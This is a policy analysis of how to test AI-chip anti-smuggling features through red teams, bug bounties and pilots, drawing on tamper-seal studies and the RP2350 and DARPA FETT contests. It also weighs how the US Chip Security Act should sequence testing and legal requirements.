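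*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) added results for 198 seals, and the team again defeated every one with low-tech methods. By 2006 the team had results for 244 designs, about 19% of which played a role in nuclear safeguards. The figures below come from *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006).

| Measure, 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
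|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The samples overlap, so adding them would count some seals twice. The two sets of times may not be comparable, because the 2006 figure covers only the time spent at the container. The team had also designed more than 20 seals of its own, so it had some interest in showing that the existing ones were poor.

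These numbers don't predict how long an AI chip's enclosure would last. Of the first 94 designs, 28 were adhesive tapes and 18 were metal cables, while only three were electronic and two were secure containers. A housing that detects drilling and wipes the chip's keys is much harder to defeat. It resembles what Johnston calls an "anti-evidence" seal, which holds a secret from the start and erases it when someone opens the container. A conventional seal has to record the tampering and keep that record safe until an inspector arrives, by which time the attacker may have erased the record or fitted a counterfeit seal.

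In the first study, each extra dollar on the price of a seal added only about one second to the average time needed to defeat it. The link between price and security may also be weak beyond seals, so a sponsor should not assume that a $2,000 enclosure is ten times as good as a $200 one.

Enclosure tests also need to cover how seals are made, applied, read and recorded, as well as the enclosure itself. Most of the 105 kinds of attack that the team identified fall into ten categories, which include altering the record of serial numbers, deceiving the electronic reader, obtaining a duplicate from the factory and interfering when someone first applies the seal. Attackers who receive an already sealed housing in a laboratory can test none of these. They should attack an enclosure that ordinary staff have installed and that ordinary inspectors will check afterwards.

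### What the report must contain

Johnston lists what a test report should state. Adapted to chips, the list would include:

- who the testers were, their experience and any conflicts of interest
- any limits the sponsor imposed before work began
- the time, equipment and samples the team used
- the time, skill and money an attacker would need to repeat each attack
- possible countermeasures

A chip sponsor should add to these every serious attempt that failed, the hours spent on it and why the team gave up. Johnston wants the findings to go to the highest appropriate level without middle managers editing them. For a proposed law, that means the regulator and the responsible legislators should receive the full report at the same time as the chipmaker. If the public version omits technical details, it should still state the limits on the team's access.

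Legislators can learn very little from a failed attack unless they know how much time and documentation the team had. Suppose a legislator thinks there is an even chance that a feature has a flaw that a smuggler could exploit. A team with two weeks and no documents might have a 10% chance of finding such a flaw if it exists. If the team finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists falls from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47%. A team with eight months and full documentation might have an 80% chance of finding it. If that team finds nothing, the probability falls from 50% to 0.2/(0.2 + 1), or about 17%.

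Sponsors can replace some of the guesswork in that calculation with a measurement. Before the test, a separate group could hide ten flaws of varying difficulty in some of the sample units. If the team finds eight, 80% is a reasonable first estimate of its chance of finding a real flaw, although real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. If it finds only two, the sponsor should take little reassurance from a report that the team found no real flaws.

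Johnston would go further and argue that an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities is worthless and needs to be redone, because every device has many. He also objects to treating an assessment as a test that a product can pass. This objection can be reconciled with a pass mark if the mark is a threshold for the cost of an attack. The team looks for the cheapest attack it can find, and the regulator compares its cost with the threshold. A useful result would therefore give the cost of the team's best attack, such as $60,000 per chip, and a report that the team found nothing would be incomplete.

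### Repair and retest

The first attack should come before tape-out. Sponsors usually called in Johnston's team when a seal was ready for production or already being produced, and by then it was mostly too late to make changes. A chip sponsor can avoid this by sending each prototype to its red team.

After each round, the manufacturer should receive the details of the attack and a deadline for repairing the feature. The original team, which knows the old weaknesses, then repeats its attack and tries close variants, since a hurried repair may block only the exact version in the report. A fresh team should also test the repaired feature, because the original team is prone to overlook the same things it overlooked the first time.

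Some flaws will never be repaired. Johnston and colleagues found that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, could often make it much more effective, but that users almost never made them. After TEE.fail, Intel could not change the encryption in processors already sold. The contract should therefore specify what happens if a flaw is not repaired. The sponsor could narrow the claim, for instance to data centres that inspectors visit every month, or withdraw it for the affected chips. Either way, the manufacturer should not be able to close the matter by declaring the attack out of scope.

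### What AI changes for testers and attackers

AI systems have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in 2026 both red teams and smugglers can use them. This matters for licence checks, firmware and the verifier's servers, which are mostly code. A manual review of the firmware that found no flaws in 2024 may now be weak evidence that it is secure. Sponsors should give testers the strongest systems available and record which ones the testers used. Sponsors may have to arrange special access, since AI companies often block requests for help with attacks.

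The evidence does not yet cover physical attacks. An AI system can read data sheets, suggest where to probe and sort through measurements, but a person still has to open the housing and solder to the board without ruining an expensive chip. Success on software tasks is weak evidence of how much faster that person would work with AI advice. The Los Alamos figures cannot settle the question because they are two decades old and the median time was only 43 seconds per seal, which left little room for improvement.

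AI is likely to reduce the cost of devising an attack more than the cost of repeating it by hand. In the earlier example, a break costs $5 million to develop and $500 to apply to each chip. If AI cut the development cost by 90%, the average cost for 2,400 chips would fall from about $2,600 to $700 per chip. If each chip instead needed $50,000 of laboratory work, the same cut in development cost would lower the average by less than 4%, from about $52,100 to $50,200. A feature that forces attackers to handle every chip separately is therefore better protected against progress in AI than one that relies on a flaw being hard to find.

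Testers could directly measure how much AI helps people defeat tamper protection. A sponsor might give 40 technicians the same inexpensive tamper-responsive box, let half of them use an AI system, and compare how many in each group succeed and how long they take. The result would not carry over exactly to a $69,000 chip, but it would be better evidence than extrapolating from software.

Developers can use the same AI systems to search their own designs for flaws before anyone attacks them, and they benefit most from doing this before tape-out. After tape-out, attackers have the advantage in hardware because they can examine the same circuit with better AI systems every year, while the chips already in data centres stay as they are.

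## Paying bounties for breaks

A bounty is open to anyone with an idea and the right equipment, whereas a red team might have six people who use the methods they know. The sponsor of a bounty pays only for results but gives up control over the effort. Nobody has to enter, and those who do may all attack the same promising component and ignore the rest. They also have little reason to record failed attempts or work out what an attack would cost on the thousandth chip, unless the rules pay for it.

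### Raspberry Pi's challenge

Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, has tested its RP2350 chip with both a bounty and a commissioned team. The RP2350 is a microcontroller (a simple processor for running devices) that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot and detectors that halt the chip when they sense a voltage glitch.

In August 2024, Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the memory where its RP2350 chip keeps keys and security settings. Under the rules in Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024), entrants had to get past secure boot, run unsigned code and use that access to read the secret. Nobody managed it in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to 31 December. It then received four valid breaks, according to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*. Hextree,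 a security training company that Raspberry Pi had commissioned to evaluate the chip, found a fifth.

| Found by | Method | Repair in the next version |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cut power to the memory at a precise moment, which switched debugging back on | New circuitry around the memory |
| Marius Muench | Glitched the voltage during a reboot, so that the chip ran unverified code | New start-up code |
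| Kévin Courdesses | Fired a laser at the back of the chip, so that it checked the wrong data | New start-up code |
| IOActive | Read the stored bits, in pairs, with an ion beam | None, only advice on storing secrets |
| Hextree (commissioned) | Used electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip locking its memory | New start-up code |

All five attacks require physical access to the chip. The rules promised a single prize, but Raspberry Pi was impressed enough to pay $20,000 for each of the four entries, $80,000 in total. At the labour rate used earlier for a red team, $20,000 pays for one month of one specialist's time. Muench described his entry as a multi-month project, so money was presumably not his only motive. The conference paper *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes the five attacks and proposes defences.

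Hextree, a commissioned team, tested how well the glitch detectors performed, whereas a contestant needed only one glitch that worked. Hextree found that even at the highest sensitivity, the detectors missed enough glitches to make attacks feasible with some effort. Raspberry Pi used the combined results to lower its estimates of how well the detectors work and how much a laser attack costs.

The repaired version, A4, came out in July 2025, almost a year after the original chip. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that engineers fixed four of the five flaws by changing some of the chip's wiring layers, which also hold the start-up code. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold more than half a million boards from the same product line. It could offer owners of the original chip no mitigation for the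 flaws that Cullen and Courdesses found.

Two years of attacks and repairs had made the chip harder to break, but in September 2026 a hardware security laboratory still extracted a secret from the repaired version. The attack destroys the chip's packaging and needs about $250,000 of laboratory equipment, according to Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026).

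### DARPA's remote contest

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used its first bug bounty, Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), to test experimental processors from a programme called SSITH, which aimed to stop attackers from exploiting hardware weaknesses through software. The designs came from Lockheed Martin, MIT, the University of Michigan, and a partnership between SRI International and the University of Cambridge.

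The contestants had only remote access to FPGA versions of the processors, hosted in Amazon's cloud (DARPA, 2020). Each processor ran programs with planted flaws, which the new hardware was supposed to make harmless.

Members of the security company Synack's vetted network could join if they had the right skills, and anyone else could try to qualify through a two-week hacking competition. Synack's contests usually last two weeks or run all year, but DARPA allowed about three months because hardware takes longer to understand.

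DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) reports that more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on more than 980 emulated processors. They found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high in severity, or about one for every 1,300 hours of work. The total is well above the roughly 7,700 hours six people would work in eight months, but each researcher averaged only about 22 hours, which is little time to learn an unfamiliar processor.

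Most of the reports came from an open challenge rather than from the planted flaws. The challenge was to write any program that an attacker could exploit despite the processor's security claims. Most of the critical vulnerabilities involved interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system, so a test of any one layer could have missed them.

Developers fixed four of the vulnerabilities during the contest and the researchers confirmed the repairs, although DARPA's programme page gives the number as three. DARPA left the rest for the final phase of SSITH. It promised cash for each discovery, but its *FETT BUG BOUNTY* (2020) gives no amounts, so the contest is little help in deciding how much to pay for a break.

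The testing platform may be its most useful legacy for AI chips. DARPA (2021) released it as open source, and a similar set-up could let hundreds of people attack the logic of an operating licence before tape-out. It could not test an enclosure or a chip's resistance to glitches, because remote contestants can't physically attack the hardware, for example with a laser, and this would have ruled out all five of the RP2350 attacks.

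### What an unclaimed prize shows

If Raspberry Pi had closed its contest after the first month, it could have announced that nobody had broken the chip, even though at least five breaks were possible. The company changed the prize and the deadline together, so nobody can say which mattered more, but Muench's months of work suggest that one month was too short.

A contest that nobody wins is evidence in the same way as a red team that finds nothing. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a feature has a break, and a 60% chance that the contest would find a break if one exists. If nobody wins, the probability that a break exists falls to (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5), or about 29%. If the contest had only a 10% chance of finding the break, the probability falls only to about 47%, as it did for the two-week red team.

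The 60% has to include the chance that the finder reports the break. If contestants would find it 60% of the time but report it in only half of those cases, the contest would reveal it 30% of the time. An unclaimed prize would then lower the estimate to about 41%.

Sponsors therefore need to know how hard people tried. Raspberry Pi's results do not include the number of entrants. A sponsor could ask teams to register and log their hours, and pay them a small amount for a usable record of a failed attempt. It could also plant a minor flaw, as in a red-team test, and offer a modest prize for finding it. If nobody found that flaw, the main prize would probably have gone unclaimed even if the feature were weak.

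A second Raspberry Pi contest shows another way to learn from a bounty that nobody has won. In July 2025, the company offered $20,000 for a practical way to recover an encryption key from signals such as the chip's power use. After three months without a winner, Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2* (2025) extended the deadline. After almost six months, the company switched off one of the main defences, provided an emulator for people without laboratory equipment and invited partial findings. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) sets a new deadline of 31 October 2026. If skilled people fail to break the weakened version, that is better evidence that the full version is secure than a few more months of failed attempts on the original. But one reader commented that the bounty was "way too low to attract those with the skills and the will", and the lack of a winner doesn't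 rule that out.

### Deciding what earns the prize

The rules should define a winning break as one that disproves the claim under test. For a location check, an entrant might have to make the verifier report for 30 days that a chip is in Malaysia while it is in a London laboratory, where a judge confirms which chip is signing. The rules should not require a particular method. IOActive used an ion beam to read the RP2350's memory directly, so its attack arguably fell outside rules that required entrants to get past secure boot. Raspberry Pi paid anyway, but a less generous sponsor could have used the wording to dismiss a real break.

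A secret value makes an entry easy to judge because an entrant who can state it must have extracted it. Apple has built similar "target flags" into its products, which a researcher can capture only by achieving a particular level of control. Apple uses the captured flag to confirm the break and help set the reward (Apple, 2025). Where judgement is unavoidable, Raspberry Pi's rules offer a model. They require three judges and give the independent one the deciding vote.

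Automatic proof is more valuable now that AI systems flood bounty programmes with reports. The Internet Bug Bounty programme temporarily stopped taking submissions because of this problem, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). A sponsor that accepts only demonstrations on real hardware or a monitored emulator can ignore most reports that merely sound plausible.

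Prizes should rise with the damage a break could do, so a class break should earn far more than a single-unit break. The amounts below are illustrative.

| What the entrant demonstrates | Prize |
|---|---|
| A leak or fault that does not yet defeat the feature | $25,000 |
| A break on one chip | $250,000 |
| A break that a hired technician can repeat on five new chips from written instructions | $1 million |
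| A break that works on every chip of the design without anyone opening them | $2 million |

The third tier would also give the sponsor a measured cost per chip, because the technician can record the hours, materials and failures. Tiers may lead someone who has broken one chip to stay quiet while trying for the larger prize. The sponsor could pay the lower prize immediately and add the difference if the same person reaches the next tier within six months. It should also promise to pay for every distinct break, as Raspberry Pi ended up doing, since a single prize gives the second-best team little reason to report.

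### Getting the chips to the researchers

A researcher can easily afford to ruin a few hundred RP2350s, but one B300 costs as much as about 60,000 of them. Suppose a researcher needs two B300s, at about $69,000 each, and six months of work worth $120,000, and has a 20% chance of winning the bounty. The total cost is $258,000, so the prize would have to be $1.29 million for the researcher to break even on average. If the sponsor supplies the chips, the break-even prize falls to $600,000.

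However, the sponsor has to buy those chips whether or not anyone wins, and equipping ten teams would cost $1.38 million. It makes sense to screen entrants first, as DARPA did, perhaps with a remote round on emulated hardware. Apple lends special research iPhones to applicants with a proven record. A sponsor can be less selective when the hardware is cheap. According to Hextree's *The RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, the company handed out a module at DEF CON, a hacking conference, for people to practice glitching the chip.

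Apple also pays bonuses for flaws in test versions of its software, because it can fix them before release. A chip sponsor has even more reason to do this, since circuits are hard to change later. It could pay extra for flaws found on an FPGA version before tape-out and hold the physical contest on the first manufactured chips.

### Legal protection, disclosure and foreign researchers

Researchers need a promise that nobody will sue them for work that follows the bounty's rules. US copyright law restricts bypassing the locks on firmware, and computer-crime law covers unauthorised access to a verifier's servers. Both leave some room for good-faith research, but few independent researchers would want to rely on that in a legal dispute with a chipmaker. Raspberry Pi could authorise attacks on its own product, but a government sponsor cannot waive a chipmaker's rights. The chipmaker and any company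 whose servers are in scope would therefore have to sign the promise too.

The prize money also has to be secure. Raspberry Pi reserved the right to cancel or change its contest at any time without notice, which may be tolerable when entrants are risking chips that cost a dollar. A team about to spend six months trying to break a B300 would reasonably want a third party to hold the money.

Disclosure is harder to settle. Cullen presented his attack at a hacking conference before Raspberry Pi had announced the winners, according to Tom's Hardware's *It looks like the Raspberry Pi RP2350 Hacking Challenge may have been*. The repaired chip went on sale about seven months after his talk. In the comments under the results, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, Eben Upton, defended openness but accepted that the best strategy may change as more vulnerable devices come into use. AI chips already used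 to enforce an export licence call for more caution. A sponsor could publish the outcome and cost of a break at once, so that legislators know about it, and withhold the instructions until a repair is available or a fixed period, such as a year, has passed. The time limit is needed because a chipmaker could otherwise keep an unfixable flaw secret indefinitely.

Export rules limit who can take part. Raspberry Pi excluded residents of Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other places, though not China, along with anyone restricted by export controls or sanctions. An American sponsor could not simply mail a B300 to a researcher in Shanghai, and showing controlled technical documents to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Some foreign researchers could still attack the public parts of a feature, such as its protocol or published firmware, or work on licensed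 hardware in a supervised laboratory. Excluding Chinese researchers would be a particular problem if the feature is meant to verify a treaty with China, because their government is the one that most needs convincing.

### What would a smuggler pay?

Apple offers $2 million for a remote iPhone attack that needs no action from the user, and more than $5 million with bonuses. It offers up to $500,000 for an attack that requires physical access to a locked device, probably the better comparison for an AI chip in its owner's hands. Google pays $1.5 million for a remote attack that takes over the security chip in its Pixel phones and persists on the device, or $750,000 if the attack doesn't persist, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

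These prizes look small compared with the profits from smuggling. At the December price of about $3 million per server in China, a $100 million deal covers about 33 servers. Those servers would cost at least $60 million less at US prices, and if only a tenth of that difference were profit, the smugglers would make $6 million. The break-even calculation for a break also suggests that the prizes are small, and a smuggler could reuse the same break on the next deal.

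A bounty does not have to match that sum, because illegal sales are risky. Suppose a smuggler offers $3 million for a break, and the finder sees a 50% chance of getting paid and puts the expected cost of arrest and a lost career at $750,000. The offer is worth $750,000 to the finder, so a legal prize of $1 million would be the better deal even without the publicity. A finder beyond the reach of US law might face almost no legal risk and would need at least $1.5 million. A dishonest finder could also sell the break and then claim the bounty. The sponsor would at least learn of the flaw and start repairing it, and smugglers who feared this would offer less.

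The strongest attackers may never enter, however large the prize. A state laboratory has no use for $2 million, and its staff could not accept it. Someone else might find the same break and report it, but the RP2350 results suggest that this can't be relied on. Five teams found five different attacks, so a state with a sixth could still have used it after Raspberry Pi fixed the others.

A bounty is therefore more useful against smugglers than against states. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has invited proposals for contests to break AI chip features, thinks that openly hostile states probably can't be prevented from tampering and that technical defences are best aimed at attackers who fear discovery. Longview's ideal applicant would run its own attacks as well as a series of contests. Its own attacks would cover the components that contestants ignore, while the contests would allow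 for ideas from outsiders.

### Rewards for reporting smugglers

Congress has also considered paying people who report illegal chip exports to BIS. The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create these rewards, in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that informants could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected if their original information led to successful enforcement. The bill would protect informants from retaliation and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report.

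A break bounty pays someone for showing that chips could be smuggled past a feature, even if nobody has smuggled any yet. A whistleblower reward pays for evidence that particular people broke the law, whatever method they used. A bookkeeper with no technical skills could earn a whistleblower reward, but a researcher who only defeated a location check in a laboratory could not. An informant would receive $5 million to $15 million from a $50 million fine, far more than most bounties pay, but nothing if the smuggler's shell company vanished before paying the fine.

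The two schemes could still reinforce each other. Mike Rounds, the senator behind the bill, has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. Any network that bought a break would have to trust everyone who knew about it not to report the deal for a reward, which should make breaks harder to sell. Tips would also provide a sample of real smuggling, which neither a contest nor a pilot can. If an informant led investigators to 400 diverted chips and the verifier had flagged only 100 of them, investigators would know it had missed 75% of that shipment and could examine the other 300 chips to find out how they escaped detection.

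## Deciding when test results justify a legal requirement

Both the May 2025 and June 2026 versions of the US Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a chip security mechanism before the department had to find out how much the mechanism would cost to defeat. Officials could still run tests first, but unless the final law sets a standard of proof, they will have to decide how much evidence is enough.

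### From a Senate bill to the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their own version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House sponsors include Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed chips.

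The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. In late June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. By November, the Senate's NDAA included the Chip Security Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Reports about Jensen Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive had by then increased support for tighter controls. House leaders of both parties backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

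On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval negotiators needed. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland, citing people familiar with the talks, reported that the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes". Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it can still drop individual measures. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort to remove a different chip bill, the Gain AI Act.

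### What Commerce would have to do, and when

Huizenga's June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is much longer than Cotton's bill and gives Commerce more time. Lawmakers circulated further revisions in November, so the final dates may differ. All the periods in the table are counted from enactment.

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
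|---|---|---|
| Report before the requirement | None | Within 210 days |
| Proposed rule | None specified | Within 270 days |
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What satisfies it | A mechanism on the product that verifies location | Audits, company attestations, pings or other methods |
| Analysis of tampering and the cost of circumvention | Within one year | Within two years, then annually for three years |
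| Stronger mechanisms later | Compulsory if Commerce finds them appropriate | Optional for Commerce |

Even with the extra time, the security analysis could still come after the requirement. The gap could be about six months under Cotton's bill and a year under the June text.

The two-year review may also leave out the location check that Commerce has already required, because its terms could be read narrowly to cover only proposed improvements. The review must cover methods of preventing tampering and any other methods of preventing unauthorised use that Commerce considers appropriate. Commerce must then assess how easily someone could defeat those methods and estimate the cost of doing so at scale. The amendment mentions updating threat models as part of the same review, but testers need those models before they start.

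The June text does not require a pilot or an adversarial test at any stage. Before the first requirement, Commerce must consult experts in hardware security, among others, and recommend mechanisms that would "effectively detect diversion and smuggling" at a reasonable cost. Commerce could meet those duties with meetings and written comments. It could also commission an adversarial test, but a busy department with a statutory deadline might decide not to. The final bill could still add a testing duty, though that would be hard to describe as a minimal change.

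A change in the Chip Security Act's wording would at least make test results useful. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026) quotes the March committee version, which called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text applies the requirement "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in the earlier report. If a red team broke a ping-based check before that report was due, Commerce could leave the check off the recommended list and accept only audits for now.

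Testing could also be less useful because both texts limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. A test could still rule out an existing technique, but a prototype that first worked six months after enactment might not be considered until the later round of improvements.

The June text also does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or features such as kill switches that may hinder a chip's functions, but it does not explicitly ban either. The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a chip already in a Malaysian data centre would not need a mechanism until someone sold or moved it in a way the requirement covers.

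### Audits need a pass mark too

Audits count as a mechanism, so Commerce could meet the one-year deadline even if no location software were ready. This partly answers the objection that the technology is untested. But inspectors can also miss things, as the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or short-notice. An owner who knew the date could bring chips back, or borrow some, before the inspectors arrived. Random visits would fix that problem but could still be slow to detect a moved chip. If an inspector comes at a random time about once a year, the chance of a visit in the 30 days after a chip moves is about 8%. To meet the 30-day standard that a location check might face, inspectors would have to come almost every month.

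The amendment also accepts periodic attestations from American companies, their subsidiaries or other entities that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including during repair and disposal. This condition is sensible for a large cloud provider that runs its own buildings. A sponsor could test it by staging chip moves, as in a pilot of a location check.

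### The case for moving now

Supporters of the Act argue that each month of testing gives smugglers another month without a check. After the Super Micro indictments, senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren urged Commerce to consider pausing licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. A location requirement would be much milder than halting those exports.

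Nvidia disputes the urgency. It told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). At the April 2026 price of a B300, the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case would contain at most about 36,000 such chips. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia has a point about scale, but detected smuggling is only a minimum for the total, and one purpose of a location check is to find the rest.

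Supporters also say that usable technology exists. Foster told Reuters in 2025 that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. He later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could comply, but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on the H100. This is good evidence that engineers can build a location check, but it does little to show whether an owner can fool one.

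Another argument is that chip firms act only under pressure. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia introduced its monitoring software seven months after Cotton's bill and, in the same week that Huang faced Congress, announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use it. The timing fits the argument, although Nvidia may also have wanted the software for commercial reasons.

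### The case for waiting

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae. Industry executives also say mandatory tracking would discourage foreign buyers and send business to Chinese competitors (Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*).

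Security specialists also worry, as they did about the Clipper chip, that a compulsory feature could create new vulnerabilities in the chips it is supposed to protect. The June text partly addresses this by not directing Commerce to require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and by listing new vulnerabilities as a subject for analysis. But that analysis is also part of the two-year review, and by then exporters might have been shipping a flawed design for a year.

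The Action Fund's best reply is that the trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act takes effect, while also opposing the law that would bring about such a deployment. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22. The criticism is fair, and the associations' position looks even weaker because their own members control the firmware and sample chips that testers need.

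A smaller test could produce results before any legal mandate exists. A pilot with 10,000 chips and an eight-month red team would need neither a mandate nor a global deployment. Supporters have shown enough to justify starting such a programme immediately, and perhaps to justify a modest software requirement backed by audits. Their evidence does not justify loosening government export limits based only on a ping from a chip.

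### Testing before ratification

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US delayed ratifying it, largely because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near each bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet officials preferred distant earthquake sensors.

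The two governments tried the methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists helped measure a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Negotiators agreed on a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

This is the best precedent for running a pilot before a legal commitment. The experiment tested the instruments in real conditions and showed whether each country could tolerate foreign inspectors and their equipment at a secret site. About two years passed between the explosions and ratification. Both countries had already said they would respect the 150-kiloton limit, so they could test verification without giving up the restriction. Export controls could likewise stay in place while testers examine a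 location check.

The experiment was a poor test of whether the measurements could detect cheating. Both sides had agreed on the approximate size of the explosions and had good reason to make the measurements succeed. Neither tried to disguise a large explosion as a small one, so the experiment resembled a voluntary deployment more than a red-team attack.

### Buying first and attacking later

American voting machines went through the stages in the opposite order. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which became law on 29 October 2002. It offered states money to replace punch-card and lever machines by the November 2004 election, or by the first federal election of 2006 if they obtained a waiver. The federal agency the law created did not adopt its own guidelines for voting systems until December 2005, so many states had to choose machines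 before those guidelines existed. The guidelines took effect two years after they were adopted.

In 2007, California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned University of California researchers to attack voting systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia that were already in use. The researchers found serious flaws in all three. Diebold's system was vulnerable to a class break, since malicious software on one machine could potentially spread through a county's election system. All three products had passed federal and state certification, which had not included enough hostile testing.

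On 3 August 2007, Bowen withdrew approval of the systems and then reapproved them with conditions. She generally allowed only one Diebold or Sequoia electronic voting machine per polling place, mainly for voters with disabilities. Counties that had recently bought many more had to find another way to run their elections.

Congress had reason to hurry, since punch cards had visibly failed and another election was coming. But it mistakenly set the deadline for buying new voting machines before the new security standards. A chip law that scheduled a requirement at one year and an analysis of tampering at two would follow the same order, although software is easier to replace than thousands of voting machines.

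### Four ways to write the law

Congress could fund tests first and legislate only after seeing the results. This gives lawmakers the best evidence before they commit, but opponents can delay the law by delaying the tests. A chipmaker could take months to supply firmware, for example, and then object that the red team had not finished. Congress would also have to find time and votes for the subject again.

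A legislature could instead pass the requirement now but bring it into force only once a feature passes a test. The law would set the pass mark and name the tester. It is harder to decide what should happen if the result is late. If the requirement stays on hold until a feature passes, firms that dislike the law have little reason to help with the test. Presuming that a feature works until it fails would let the requirement take effect without a finished test.

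A fallback could solve this problem. From a fixed date, exported chips would need frequent random audits, and a location check could replace most of those audits once it passed testing. Audits are expensive and disruptive, so a chipmaker whose customers wanted fewer of them would have a reason to send the testers good samples quickly.

A law can also specify an outcome and leave the method to industry, as the June text mostly does. It requires "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted to a destination of concern, and lets Commerce vary the accepted mechanisms by region and company. This gives engineers room to improve their designs, but the text doesn't define how reliable a mechanism has to be. Companies will favour the cheapest method that Commerce accepts. According to Infobae, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signal-based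 checks were the cheapest of the main options, so many firms may choose pings even if no law names them. Commerce would need test results to know whether those pings were as reliable as the audits they replaced.

Finally, the government could reward adoption with easier licences, as CNAS proposed. The June text takes a step in this direction by requiring Commerce to recommend ways to make export rules more flexible for chips with security mechanisms. A reward avoids forcing an immature feature on everyone, but if the feature is weak, it also attracts smugglers who can defeat the check and use the faster licence to get chips. The government should therefore require stronger evidence for easing licences than for adding a check to existing controls.

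For a software location check, the law should probably require an outcome, use random audits as the fallback, and include a test for deciding when pings can replace the audits. Congress should wait for prototype results before requiring features built into the circuit, because a mistake would last as long as the chips.

### When a test is worth the delay

A rough calculation can show how much delay a test justifies. Let *p* be the chance that a feature has a flaw that smugglers can exploit, and *d* the chance that the test would find it. Let *m* be the delay in months, *B* the monthly benefit of a sound feature, and *L* the loss from legally requiring a flawed one. Testing first is better if *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *m* × *B*. This assumes that a flawed feature has no benefits and that the test never rejects a sound one.

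In the earlier example, there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and an eight-month red team has an 80% chance of finding it. The left side is 0.4 × *L* and the right side is 4 × *B*, so the test is worthwhile if the harm from a flawed law would exceed the benefit of having a sound feature for ten months. If six of the eight months overlap with drafting the rule, the test delays the law by only two months, and the harm has to exceed only two and a half months of benefit.

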